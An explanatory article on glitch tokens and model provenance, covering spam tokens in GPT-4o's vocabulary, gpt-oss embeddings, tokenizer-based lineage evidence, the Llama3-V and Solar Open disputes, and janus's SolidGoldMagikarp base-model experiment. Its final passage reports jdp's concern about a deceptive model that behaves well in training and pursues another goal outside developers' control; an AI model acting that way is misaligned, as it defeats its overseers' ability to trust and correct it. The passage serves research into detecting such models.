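Overlap in glitch tokens can be misleading, as the GPT-4 group shows. StableLM2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 all fail on " ForCanBeConverted", which is unsurprising because the entry they inherited is a fragment of the longer " ForCanBeConvertedToF". OpenAI's rules for splitting text also allow tokens to start with punctuation, as "$PostalCodesNL" does. The tokenizer produces that token only when a dollar sign comes directly before the name, so most training corpora will contain few examples of it.

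The counts for this group are also hard to compare. Alibaba and Meta added different tokens, and some of these are also under-trained, including archaic Chinese characters in Qwen1.5. For Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the shortlisted tokens failed, so the shortlist was probably too short and the true count is likely higher than 2,450.

### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

GPT-4o's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had native speakers label all of GPT-4o's tokens with three or more Chinese characters. They classed 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of the 773, 459 concern online gambling and 219 are adult content. The rest come from video sites or unofficial game servers, or are out-of-place phrases such as "leave something for the master".

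A web page in mC4, a public multilingual dataset, suggests how such phrases become frequent. The page is a Chinese news article with spam at its top and bottom, and the name of one lottery game appears on it 67 times. Repetition like this could give a phrase its own token even if few people write it.

Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to explain and repeat the polluted phrases and, for comparison, normal Chinese tokens. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

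| Model | Explains normal | Explains polluted | Repeats normal | Repeats polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits these phrases into several tokens, and it repeated every phrase. But it explained them less well than normal phrases, so the later models probably had trouble explaining them partly because the phrases are obscure. The repetition results are better evidence that the tokens themselves cause the failures.

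GPT-4's older vocabulary contains none of the polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues take this as a possible sign of a cleaner corpus, but it is weak evidence because that vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. The percentages they report imply that Llama 3's vocabulary, which includes GPT-4's, has only about 104 such tokens, so GPT-4's cannot have more.

Similar caution applies to their results for other developers' vocabularies, because a fine-tuned language model labelled those tokens. It classed 17 tokens in DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary as polluted, including ordinary phrases such as "sex life" and "play game".

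Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam there was. BPE gives frequent tokens low IDs, so a token's ID is a rough guide to its frequency. They fitted this relationship on four public datasets:

*F*(*i*) = *a* · *i*ᵇ

Here *F*(*i*) is the frequency of the token with ID *i*, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants, with *b* negative. As a check, they estimated the polluted share of the Chinese text in mC4 at 3.13%. The true share was 2.14%, so the estimate was too high by almost half, but it was the right order of magnitude.

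Zhang and colleagues estimate that web pages related to one Japanese adult-film performer make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. They started from her name, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's tokenizer. When they added such pages to The Pile at this rate and built a new tokenizer, her name received the ID 181,497, close to the real one. Other mixtures might produce the same ID, and they acknowledge that they cannot verify the 0.5% estimate without OpenAI's data.

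Their more striking claim is that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". The two token IDs differ by less than 2%, so the fitted relationship should give them similar frequencies. Most of the difference seems to come from another step in the calculation, which multiplies each frequency by the token's length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, a ratio of 2.5.

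Even a perfect estimate from token IDs would describe only the tokenizer's corpus. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares GPT-2's token IDs with token frequencies in nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Tokens with higher IDs tend to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.725. But many of the 141 known glitch tokens in the comparison never occur in OpenWebText, although each was frequent enough in the tokenizer's corpus to enter the vocabulary.

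### What the gpt-oss weights add

The open gpt-oss models use an extended copy of GPT-4o's vocabulary, so their weights can show what happened to the spam tokens during training. OpenAI describes the pretraining data only in general terms, as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) measured the length of every row in the embedding table. About 936 rows are much shorter than the rest, with a length of around 2. They belong to reserved special tokens, a few single bytes and one strange byte sequence, which is consistent with weight decay shrinking the rows of tokens that never occur in training. Many of the spam tokens instead have unusually long rows.

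Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked models from the gpt-oss and GPT-5 families to translate each one and name its language. All the models recognised a phrase advertising free explicit videos and some other tokens, but they failed on many of the rest. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly.

A correct translation is good evidence that the token was in the model's training text, because the model receives only an ID and cannot work out the meaning from the characters. The translation does not show where the phrase came from, but recognition correlated moderately (0.448) with the number of search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some projects there contain spam, and others are lists of words for content filters to block, so OpenAI's models may have learned some of these phrases from those lists.

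The tokens that the model fails to recognise are harder to interpret. Finke considers them unlikely to have been in the training data, but their long rows suggest otherwise. If the model has separate input and output tables, an input row can grow only when its token occurs in the text. A commenter on the post objected that many factors affect row length and that Finke had not established whether the tables were separate. The very short rows suggest that the tables are separate, because output updates to a shared table would also have moved the rows of tokens absent from the training data.

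Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both the long rows and the failures. Spam phrases appear next to one another in long lists, so a model may learn that they belong together without learning what they mean. Nobody has tested this directly on gpt-oss.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) examined the output table instead. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the rows of a table vary, and Miyashita listed the tokens with the highest scores along each direction. In gpt-oss-120b, separate directions grouped punctuation, software terms and Chinese characters. A score based on the same decomposition also picked out token 137606 (a Chinese phrase about a plant encyclopedia), which users already knew as a glitch token.

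Another of Miyashita's results shows why the grouping is doubtful evidence about training data. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the tightest cluster consists of words spelled with the long s, a letter that printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's pretraining corpus contained a substantial amount of old printed text. However, Land and Bartolo found many under-trained tokens with the long s in the first Gemma models, which use the same vocabulary. The output rows of under-trained tokens tend to point in a similar direction, so a tight cluster may mean that these words rarely appeared in the model's training data. In that case, the old printed text would have been mainly in the tokenizer's corpus.

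### Rare languages in DeepSeek-V3

Both kinds of inference also apply to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a search of its vocabulary through the API. The author removed entries with non-standard characters, including nearly all the Chinese ones, which reduced the list from 128,000 to 70,698. The author then asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each remaining token, using two slightly different prompts.

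Many failures were fragments, such as "CHANTABILITY", which the model turned into "MERCHANTABILITY". These result from the tokenizer's merges and provide no information about the model's training text. Another large group came from Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. The model treated several of these words, including "Kapunoang" and "kinadul", almost as blanks, replacing them with a random plausible word, a copy of the previous word or nothing. The author guesses that these words appeared rarely or never in the training text, which could happen if the developers built the tokenizer on a different dataset.

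The tokenizer's corpus was small enough to make such a mismatch plausible. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek trained the tokenizer on 24 GB of multilingual text. In a corpus that small, one site in a minor language could repeat strings often enough for them to become tokens.

DeepSeek learned something about at least one Cebuano word. "Kasarangang" means "moderate", but the model often replaced it with "temperature" or "°C". The author traces this to Cebuano Wikipedia, where the word frequently describes temperatures. If so, the model's training text shared some material with the tokenizer's corpus, but too little for the model to learn the word properly.

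The search probably missed some glitch tokens. Both prompts put the token in quotation marks, and a commenter pointed out that the tokenizer then splits "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" into several pieces, so the model never received that token. Since DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, Land and Bartolo's indicators could help show which Cebuano tokens were absent from training and which were only rare.

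## How strongly does a shared tokenizer point to a shared origin?

If two models turn out to have the same vocabulary, the chance that they also share weights goes up. How far it goes up depends on how often unrelated models share a vocabulary too. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if two models share weights, divided by the probability of a match if they do not:

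*LR* = *P*(match | shared weights) / *P*(match | no shared weights)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after the match = *LR* × odds before the match

As an invented example, suppose 10% of the pairs an investigator might compare share weights, so the odds are 1 to 9. Tokenizers match in 90% of the related pairs and 20% of the unrelated ones. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the odds of shared weights to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. If the two models instead share a rare private feature, found in 90% of related pairs but only 0.1% of unrelated ones, the ratio is 900 and the odds become 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

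The same example in numbers of pairs:

| | Tokenizers match | Rare feature matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 related pairs | 90 | 90 |
| 900 unrelated pairs | 180 | about 1 |
| Share of the matches that are related | 33% | 99% |

Both tests find the related pairs equally well. The whole difference comes from the unrelated pairs, so those are the ones that need evidence.

### How often unrelated models match

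Two unrelated models can match because their tokenizers differ but happen to agree on the test texts, or because their developers use the same tokenizer. Write *r* for the share of unrelated pairs with the same tokenizer and *c* for the probability that two different tokenizers agree on every text in the test:

*P*(match | no shared weights) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

Testing longer and more varied texts brings *c* closer to zero but does not change *r*, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*r*, however good the test is.

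Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) provide evidence on both quantities in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*. As part of a study of why language models prefer American English, they compared nine tokenizers from developers in six countries. They ran each one on 1,813 American word forms, their British equivalents and two sets of longer texts. The table gives the percentage of strings that each tokenizer splits in exactly the same places as GPT-4's.

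| Tokenizer | American forms | British forms | Validation texts | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 77 | 40 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67 | 70 | 48 | 25 |
| Mistral Small | 65 | 67 | 26 | 10 |
| Falcon3 | 59 | 59 | 12 | 5 |
| Velvet | 21 | 36 | 20 | 9 |

DeepSeek built its own tokenizer, yet its results match those of GPT-4's tokenizer on about two thirds of the single words. On the answers, which are about 50 words long, they match only a quarter of the time. As in Xi's measurements, coincidental matches are mainly a problem for short tests.

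StableLM-2 and Llama 3.3 have overlapping vocabularies because their developers both reused GPT-4's published vocabulary. Stability AI kept all 100,256 tokens with their original IDs for StableLM-2, and Meta added more tokens for Llama 3.3. GPT-4 is a closed model, so neither company could simply have continued training from its weights.

GPT-4o's vocabulary shares many strings with GPT-4's, but the strings have different IDs and the tokenizer splits text differently. Counting shared strings is therefore a poor way to recognise a copied tokenizer. Nayeem and Rafiei also check whether the shared strings have the same IDs and whether both tokenizers split text in the same places.

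The nine tokenizers in their sample make 36 pairs. In three of these (GPT-4 with StableLM-2, GPT-4 with Llama 3.3, and StableLM-2 with Llama 3.3), both models use GPT-4's vocabulary or an extension of it. This puts *r* at roughly 8%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 12. Even a perfect test would then raise a 10% probability of shared origin only to 57%.

The nine tokenizers are not a random sample, and the average hides large differences between vocabularies. Two of the other eight models use GPT-4's vocabulary, but none uses DeepSeek's. A match with a popular vocabulary is weaker evidence of a shared origin than a match with one that only its developer is known to use.

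Developers also reuse their own tokenizers, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025 and Zhipu did for GLM-5.3-Flash in 2026. A matching vocabulary may then correctly identify the developer without showing whether the company trained one model from the other. The question people had about Ox Alpha was who developed it.

### The odds before the test

The 10% in the example matters as much as the likelihood ratio, and it varies with the kind of model. Câmara, who declares a commercial interest, writes that most models in use outside the United States and China are fine-tuned from a handful of pretrained families. Many developers openly say that they built on an existing model. For example, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes Cisco's Antares 1B, which starts from an IBM model, and BTL-3, a small set of additional weights for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

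An investigator might reasonably start with a 50% probability of shared origin for a new model from a small company. The ordinary tokenizer match from the example, with its ratio of 4.5, would raise that probability to 82%. For two flagship models from rival laboratories, a starting probability of 1% may be more sensible, and the same match would raise it to about 4%.

An investigator who checks many candidates must also account for the greater chance of a coincidental match. If each unrelated candidate independently has an 8% chance of matching, the chance that at least one of ten will match is about 57%.

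### When related models do not match

A mismatch is evidence against a shared origin. With the invented figures, tokenizers fail to match in 10% of related pairs and 80% of unrelated ones, so a mismatch is one-eighth as likely if the models are related. It would lower the probability of a shared origin from 10% to about 1.4%, or from 50% to about 11%.

These results depend on the assumption that 90% of related pairs match, and that figure may be too high. For example, Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model built on Mistral 7B, has 48,000 tokens where Mistral has 32,000. When Land and Bartolo plotted the indicators for under-trained tokens, the added tokens formed a separate cluster. The older part of the vocabulary still resembles Mistral's, and one unassigned Unicode character and the fragment " febbra" are under-trained in both models. But the two models would produce different token counts on Japanese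 text, which could lead an outsider to call them unrelated.

A developer can also keep the vocabulary and change the rules for dividing text. StableLM-2 matches GPT-4 on every word in the table but on only 81% of the longer texts. Land and Bartolo report that Stability AI made the tokenizer split numbers into single digits, which probably explains much of the gap. Token counts could then differ for any text with a year or a price, even though the shared IDs are identical.

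Developers also change tokenizers between versions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, so two models with different tokenizers may still come from the same developer. Measurement also introduces errors, as when Chen's token counts missed two same-family pairs. If only 60% of related pairs matched, a mismatch would lower the probability that two models are related from 50% to 33%, instead of to 11%.

An outsider can avoid some of these errors by asking whether one vocabulary contains the other. Nayeem and Rafiei use a measure that depends on the direction of the comparison. For vocabularies *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ, it is

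*S*(*i* → *j*) = |*V*ᵢ ∩ *V*ⱼ| / |*V*ᵢ|

If Rakuten kept every Mistral token, its vocabulary contains 100% of Mistral's tokens, while Mistral's contains 67% of Rakuten's. This asymmetry is expected when one tokenizer extends another.

### Which features are rare enough to matter

Tokenizer features differ mainly in how easily an unrelated developer could end up with the same ones. The following list goes roughly from the most common features to the rarest.

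| Feature | Example | How an unrelated model could share it |
|---|---|---|
| A public vocabulary | GPT-4's 100,256 tokens | its developer downloads the tokenizer |
| A configuration error | special tokens that the tokenizer wrongly splits | both developers use the same faulty software |
| One developer's additions | Rakuten's Japanese tokens | its developer copies the extended file |
| Custom special tokens, before release | control tokens for an unpublished model | its developer obtains a leaked file |

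Nobody would choose an error, so a shared one can suggest a shared origin, but it is strong evidence only if the error originated in one developer's own files. Land and Bartolo found the same fault in the tokenizers of Gemma, from Google, and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Both split special tokens for HTML tags that they should have kept whole. In the Command R models, odd tokens made from the English flag and invisible characters came from an open-source program for processing Wikipedia pages. Anyone else who used that program could have the same tokens.

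A matching special token is also much stronger evidence of a shared origin if the match dates from before the developer published the tokenizer. Until then the token is private, and afterward anyone can copy it.

Several matches are not always stronger evidence than one. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the features are independent, and the entries in a tokenizer file are not, because a developer who copies the file gets all of them. StableLM-2's 100,256 matching IDs are one piece of evidence that Stability AI reused the vocabulary, and the glitch tokens that come with them add little.

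A developer can copy a tokenizer file, including its rarest entries, without using the weights published beside it, so the 0.1% in the example would be too low for any feature that is already public. In two recent disputes over whether a developer had used another company's weights, the decisive evidence came from outside the tokenizer.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, a team from Stanford announced Llama3-V, a model for text and images. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the team claimed that the model could surpass OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost only $500 to train. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

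Hugging Face user pzc163 made the accusation in a post whose title begins *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*. The two projects had the same model structure and very similar code with renamed variables. Their tokenizers were also identical, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had newly defined.

Both projects built on Meta's Llama 3, so both would have had its vocabulary even if neither had copied the other. Only the handful of special tokens in that tokenizer could distinguish copying from a common starting point.

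The Llama3-V team replied that its tokenizer came from an older model, MiniCPM-V 2. But pzc163 pointed out that the two files differ in size and that MiniCPM-V 2 came out before Llama 3, so its tokenizer could not have been Llama 3's with a few additions. This is good evidence that the team copied the newer file, but it does not by itself show that the team also took the weights.

The MiniCPM developers then examined the weights and posted their results in the same thread. They could run the Llama3-V weights with their own code after changing the parameter names. Their own model also had a feature they had never announced: it could read characters from bamboo strips of China's Warring States period, because they had trained it on unpublished images that they had scanned and labelled themselves.

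They gave 1,000 such images to several models built on Llama 3 and counted how often each pair of models returned exactly the same answer. Llama3-V and MiniCPM agreed on 87% of the images, and no other pair agreed on any.

The errors are even stronger evidence of a shared origin. Llama3-V was wrong on 236 images and MiniCPM on 194, and both were wrong on 182 of the same images. Both models were therefore right on 752 images. Since they gave the same answer on about 870, they must have made the same mistake on roughly 118. Two independent models could both misread a badly worn character, but they would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer this often, because many wrong answers are possible.

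The developers found that a copy of their own model with random noise added to its weights produced nearly the same figures as Llama3-V. They were a party to the dispute, and outsiders did not have the bamboo images, but the developers uploaded the Llama3-V weights for others to examine.

Two members of the Llama3-V team apologised in early June. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes their admission that the architecture was "very similar". In the statement quoted by TechNode, they apologised for not verifying the model's originality and said a third member had written the code. They do not admit to copying weights in either quotation. The evidence that weights were copied is the technical comparison, especially the answers that depended on unpublished training data.

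### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

The accusation in the second case turned out to be unfounded. The Korean company Upstage developed Solar Open 100B for a government programme that required participants to train models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko relied on a 96.8% similarity between certain LayerNorm weights. These weights scale the vectors inside each block and make up less than 0.001% of the model.

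The similarity measure was the cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so the vectors of any two models point in roughly the same direction. For example, the invented vectors (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine of 0.995, although their values rise and fall in different places. Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine gives the Pearson correlation, which is exactly 0 for these two.

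Ko's company, Sionic AI, repeated the analysis in this way and withdrew its earlier conclusion. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds INTELLECT-3 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE as controls. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is independent of both models in the dispute.

| Pair | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
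| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The original argument included no estimate of the cosine similarity between unrelated models. A cosine similarity of 0.95 or more occurs whether or not two models share weights, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is not evidence of derivation. Correlation does distinguish related from unrelated models in the known cases. It stayed near 1 between INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air even though fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the LayerNorm values in INTELLECT-3's first three layers.

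Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM-4.5-Air, in case Upstage had shifted the layers, and found no correlation. It still thinks LayerNorm weights aren't enough to settle the question, because they are a tiny part of the model.

The tokenizer was a side issue in this dispute. Upstage's chief executive, Kim, rejected the claim that Solar Open used another model's tokenizer unchanged. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, he said Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 entries and the other model's has about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. The shared entries make up 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, whereas Kim said tokenizers of the same family generally share more than 70%.

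The 70% rule is unreliable. Rakuten 7B would fail it, because at most 67% of its entries can come from Mistral 7B. Measuring the overlap in the opposite direction gives Upstage a better argument. If Upstage had extended the other model's vocabulary, nearly all of that model's 150,000 entries should appear in Solar Open's vocabulary, but only about 53% do. This makes a copied tokenizer unlikely, but it doesn't rule out copied weights, because a developer can give a trained model a new tokenizer.

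Kim also argued that a developer may borrow architectural ideas and still train a model from scratch. Such borrowing is common and often done openly. Raschka notes, for example, that Upstage's later Solar Open 2 uses a type of attention layer from Moonshot AI's Kimi models. A similar architecture is therefore weak evidence of lineage, as is a shared public vocabulary.

On 2 January, Upstage presented its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government and streamed the session online. Ko apologised the next day for going public before cross-checking the claim. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) also reports that the dispute ended with an apology and technical verification.

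Upstage selected these records itself, but they are more direct evidence than any comparison of finished models. A company that starts from another developer's weights has no genuine checkpoints from when the model could barely predict text. It would have to fabricate a series leading step by step from random numbers to the released weights.

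## Can the answer to a glitch token identify a model's base model?

In the Llama3-V dispute, the best evidence of copied weights was that two models often gave the same wrong answer in a test that depended on unpublished images. Glitch tokens might allow a similar test without private data, because some models replace them with a specific wrong word. ChatGPT, for example, returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

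The vocabulary and the training text mainly determine which tokens fail. But nothing in the tokenizer connects " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", so if two models both substitute "distribute" for it, the reason probably lies in their weights or training data.

In February 2023 two pseudonymous researchers, janus and jdp, proposed using such wrong answers to identify a model's base model. janus ran an experiment on OpenAI's models, and jdp supplied the wider theory.

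### The argument from initialization

If a token never occurs in training, its row in the input embedding matrix may keep its random initial direction. By chance, that direction will be closer to the rows of some words than to those of others, and the model may treat the token as one of the nearby words. In a second model initialized with different random numbers, the row would point in a different direction, and the model would treat the token as a different word.

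Models should therefore give correlated wrong answers if they come from the same initialization, but not if their initializations differ, even when they have the same vocabulary and leave the same tokens untrained.

janus offered this explanation as a guess, and it has some difficulties. In models with tied embeddings, the updates that all absent tokens share should weaken whatever was individual about each row. janus also suggested that the rows seem meaningful to the model because they lie near the centre of the embedding space and look typical. But *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports the opposite position for GPT-2 XL. Still, ChatGPT gave different answers to different glitch tokens, so their rows cannot have become interchangeable.

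### The experiment with " SolidGoldMagikarp"

At the time, OpenAI's API offered several base models as well as Instruct models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. All had nearly the same vocabulary, so differences in their answers could not come from how the tokenizer split the string.

The first clue came from the models' replies. According to a post of 2 February in the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), the base model code-davinci-002 often produced both "distribute" and "disperse". ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably produced "distribute", and text-davinci-002 reliably produced "disperse". Instruct models from outside this group behaved quite differently.

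Reading replies did not work for the smaller base models because their output was too random, so janus compared probabilities instead. janus first asked an Instruct model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and found a token that it strongly favoured as the start of its answer. janus then gave the same prompt to five base models and looked up the probability each assigned to that token. If one gave it an unusually high probability, that model was the likely base.

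The table shows the two base models with the highest probabilities in each case, and the ratio between them.

| Instruct model | Token | Probability | Highest base model | Second-highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Re | 24.43% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | An | 65.17% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | Go | 11.91% | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 388 |
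| text-davinci-001 | inc | 67.23% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | e | 22.75% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% | 1.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | dis | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.04% | davinci, 0.04% | 856 |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | 99.84% | code-davinci-002, 32.74% | ada, 0.06% | 578 |

The last two rows are the best evidence, because janus already knew that code-davinci-002 was the base of both models. code-davinci-002 divided most of its probability between "dis" and "dist", the beginnings of "disperse" and "distribute", and each Instruct model's answer began with one of them. The curie match is also clear. janus found no base for text-davinci-001 or davinci-instruct-beta, because no base model gave much probability to the tokens they answered with.

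Someone who compared only the final answers of code-davinci-002's two descendants would have counted them as a mismatch. text-davinci-003 gave "dis" a probability of 0.15%, and text-davinci-002 gave "dist" about 0.0000004%. janus attributed the second figure to text-davinci-002's tendency to concentrate nearly all its probability on its first choice.

### How much the matches show

The expected base ranked first for five of the seven Instruct models. If the answers contained no information, each model would have a one-in-five chance of matching its expected base, and the probability of five or more matches would be about 0.5%. But the true probability is higher, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are not independent cases. janus also used three versions of the prompt, two of which included the opening words of an answer, such as "The word is", and this choice could have favoured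 the hypothesis.

The weak matches add little evidence. One commenter pointed out that babbage stands out more clearly as the base of text-davinci-001 (a ratio of 2.5 in the table) than ada does as the base of text-ada-001 (1.5). Of these two results, janus counted only the ada one as a match. Under a rule loose enough to accept ada, babbage would also count as the base of text-davinci-001, although the names suggest a davinci model.

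Another commenter asked for false-positive and false-negative rates, measured on models of known origin and preferably with somebody trying to defeat the test. janus had no such rates. The published probabilities are for one token, although janus reported similar results for others. All the models tested came from one company.

The experiment also didn't compare glitch tokens with ordinary words. An Instruct model inherits many preferences from its base, so it might have matched that base just as well if janus had asked it to repeat "umbrella". The results therefore do not show that glitch tokens identify a base model better than other prompts would.

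They also don't confirm the argument about initialization, because text-davinci-003 started from the finished weights of code-davinci-002. The two models therefore share everything the base model learned, not just its original random numbers. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to train two models from the same random numbers on different text and check whether they still confuse glitch tokens with the same words.

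### Traces of the random seed in the weights

Later research has tested whether initialization leaves a lasting trace, which is part of the premise. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this trace in a model's general preferences instead of its reactions to glitch tokens. Software generates a model's starting weights from a number called the random seed, so two models with the same design and seed begin with identical weights.

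Even before training, a transformer can predict some tokens far more often than others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the top prediction for each. If all the tokens in a vocabulary of about 50,000 were equally likely, each would be the top prediction about 0.002% of the time. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, token 23,062 was the top prediction for 6.35% of the longest sequences with one random seed, and token 20,694 was the top prediction for 10.20% with another. The two models had the same embedding tables, so the difference came from the random initial weights in their transformer blocks. The effect was much weaker in small Llama 2-style models, where no token exceeded 0.1%.

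The cause is that the layers push different inputs towards a shared direction. Suppose a share ρ of each vector's squared length lies along that direction and the rest is random. An untrained attention layer roughly averages the vectors of *T* positions. The shared part survives the averaging, while the squared length of the random part falls to 1/*T* of its former value. The new share is then

ρ′ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*T*)

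In the experiment, the first layer that processes positions separately raised the average cosine similarity between different sequences to 0.31. With ρ at 0.31 and *T* at 128, the formula gives 0.98 after one attention layer, which matches the measured value. Because the vectors for very different inputs become so similar, the model tends to choose the same few tokens for all of them. The direction these vectors share, and therefore the choice of tokens, depends on the seed.

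Training overwrites most of this. In SeedPrints, the correlation between the preferences of an untrained model and those of its trained version is only about 0.006. The detection test uses Kendall's correlation, which compares how two models rank pairs of inputs:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A value of 0.006 would mean that the models rank 50.3% of the pairs the same way. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically produces values about 0.007 above or below zero, so one output dimension could not reveal the seed. The test therefore pools many dimensions. It selects those with the lowest average scores in both models, calculates τ for each, and checks whether the values are higher than random numbers would give.

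Tong and colleagues trained four small models on the same text in the same order, varying only the random seed. The test matched every trained model to its own initialization and rejected all four mismatched pairs they report. It also linked one model to versions further trained on children's stories or on program code. Four older methods that compare weights or internal representations failed to detect this link after training on code.

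The test also did well on 58 public models, but this is weaker evidence that the seed persists. The related models in that set descend from finished weights, as the OpenAI models do, so they share much more than a seed.

Outsiders cannot run SeedPrints through an ordinary API because it feeds random vectors into the model in place of token embeddings, then reads either the last hidden vectors or the scores for the whole vocabulary. The trace it finds is spread over many dimensions and is far too weak to explain why a model turns one string into "distribute".

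### Traces in the text alone

Generated text contains a weaker trace of the initialization. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, but from different starting weights. They collected up to a million texts from each model and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. It was right 39.9% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When they continued training to a trillion tokens, the models became harder to distinguish.

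A success rate of 39.9% is too low to identify a model reliably from one text, but it can be enough over many. If the errors are independent and split evenly between the other two models, the correct model would be chosen about 100 more times than either of the others over 1,000 texts, with a typical random variation of about 26. However, the tester first needs a large sample from every candidate. The result also shows only that different initializations lead to slightly different text, while the argument about glitch tokens requires that models with the same initialization remain alike when their training data differs.

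Tests for a shared base model do not need to detect anything so faint, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use a procedure much like janus's, but with many ordinary prompts. They send *T* random prompts to the suspect model *g* and the possible parent *f*, and calculate how often the first output token is the same:

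μ = (number of prompts with *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)) / *T*

They repeat this with several control models unrelated to the suspect, and count the suspect as derived only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. The other four base models served as similar controls in janus's experiment, but janus didn't use a statistical test.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. The commenter had asked for error rates of this kind, and the method achieved them without glitch tokens. It can miss a relationship after heavy fine-tuning, and similar training data can produce a false match.

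Nikolić and colleagues avoid openings such as "To be or not to", since nearly every model would continue them the same way. Their prompts resemble glitch tokens in that the training data does not determine the answer, which makes a model's own tendencies easier to see. It is still unclear whether glitch tokens are better for this than other unpredictable prompts. *LLMmap* (2024), which describes a tool for identifying models from their replies, calls glitch tokens a promising addition but considers their robustness uncertain and leaves them out of the tool.

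### Could the answers reveal how a model generalizes?

jdp hoped to learn more from such answers than a model's ancestry. A model's generalization strategy, in this argument, is the way it handles inputs unlike those in its training data. Two models could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. The case that worried jdp was a deceptive model, which does what its developers want while it is in training and pursues another goal once it is outside their control.

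The proposal depends on several assumptions about training. jdp expected that separate runs can end in different basins, which are regions of good solutions separated by worse ones. Researchers can look for such a barrier by averaging the weights of models A and B and measuring the error, or loss, of the result:

*B* = *L*((*W*_A + *W*_B)/2) − (*L*(*W*_A) + *L*(*W*_B))/2

A large *B* indicates a barrier. Many barriers exist only because the two networks have their neurons in a different order, so researchers must first match up the neurons. jdp assumed that some of the remaining barriers separate different generalization strategies, and that a training run settles into its basin early.

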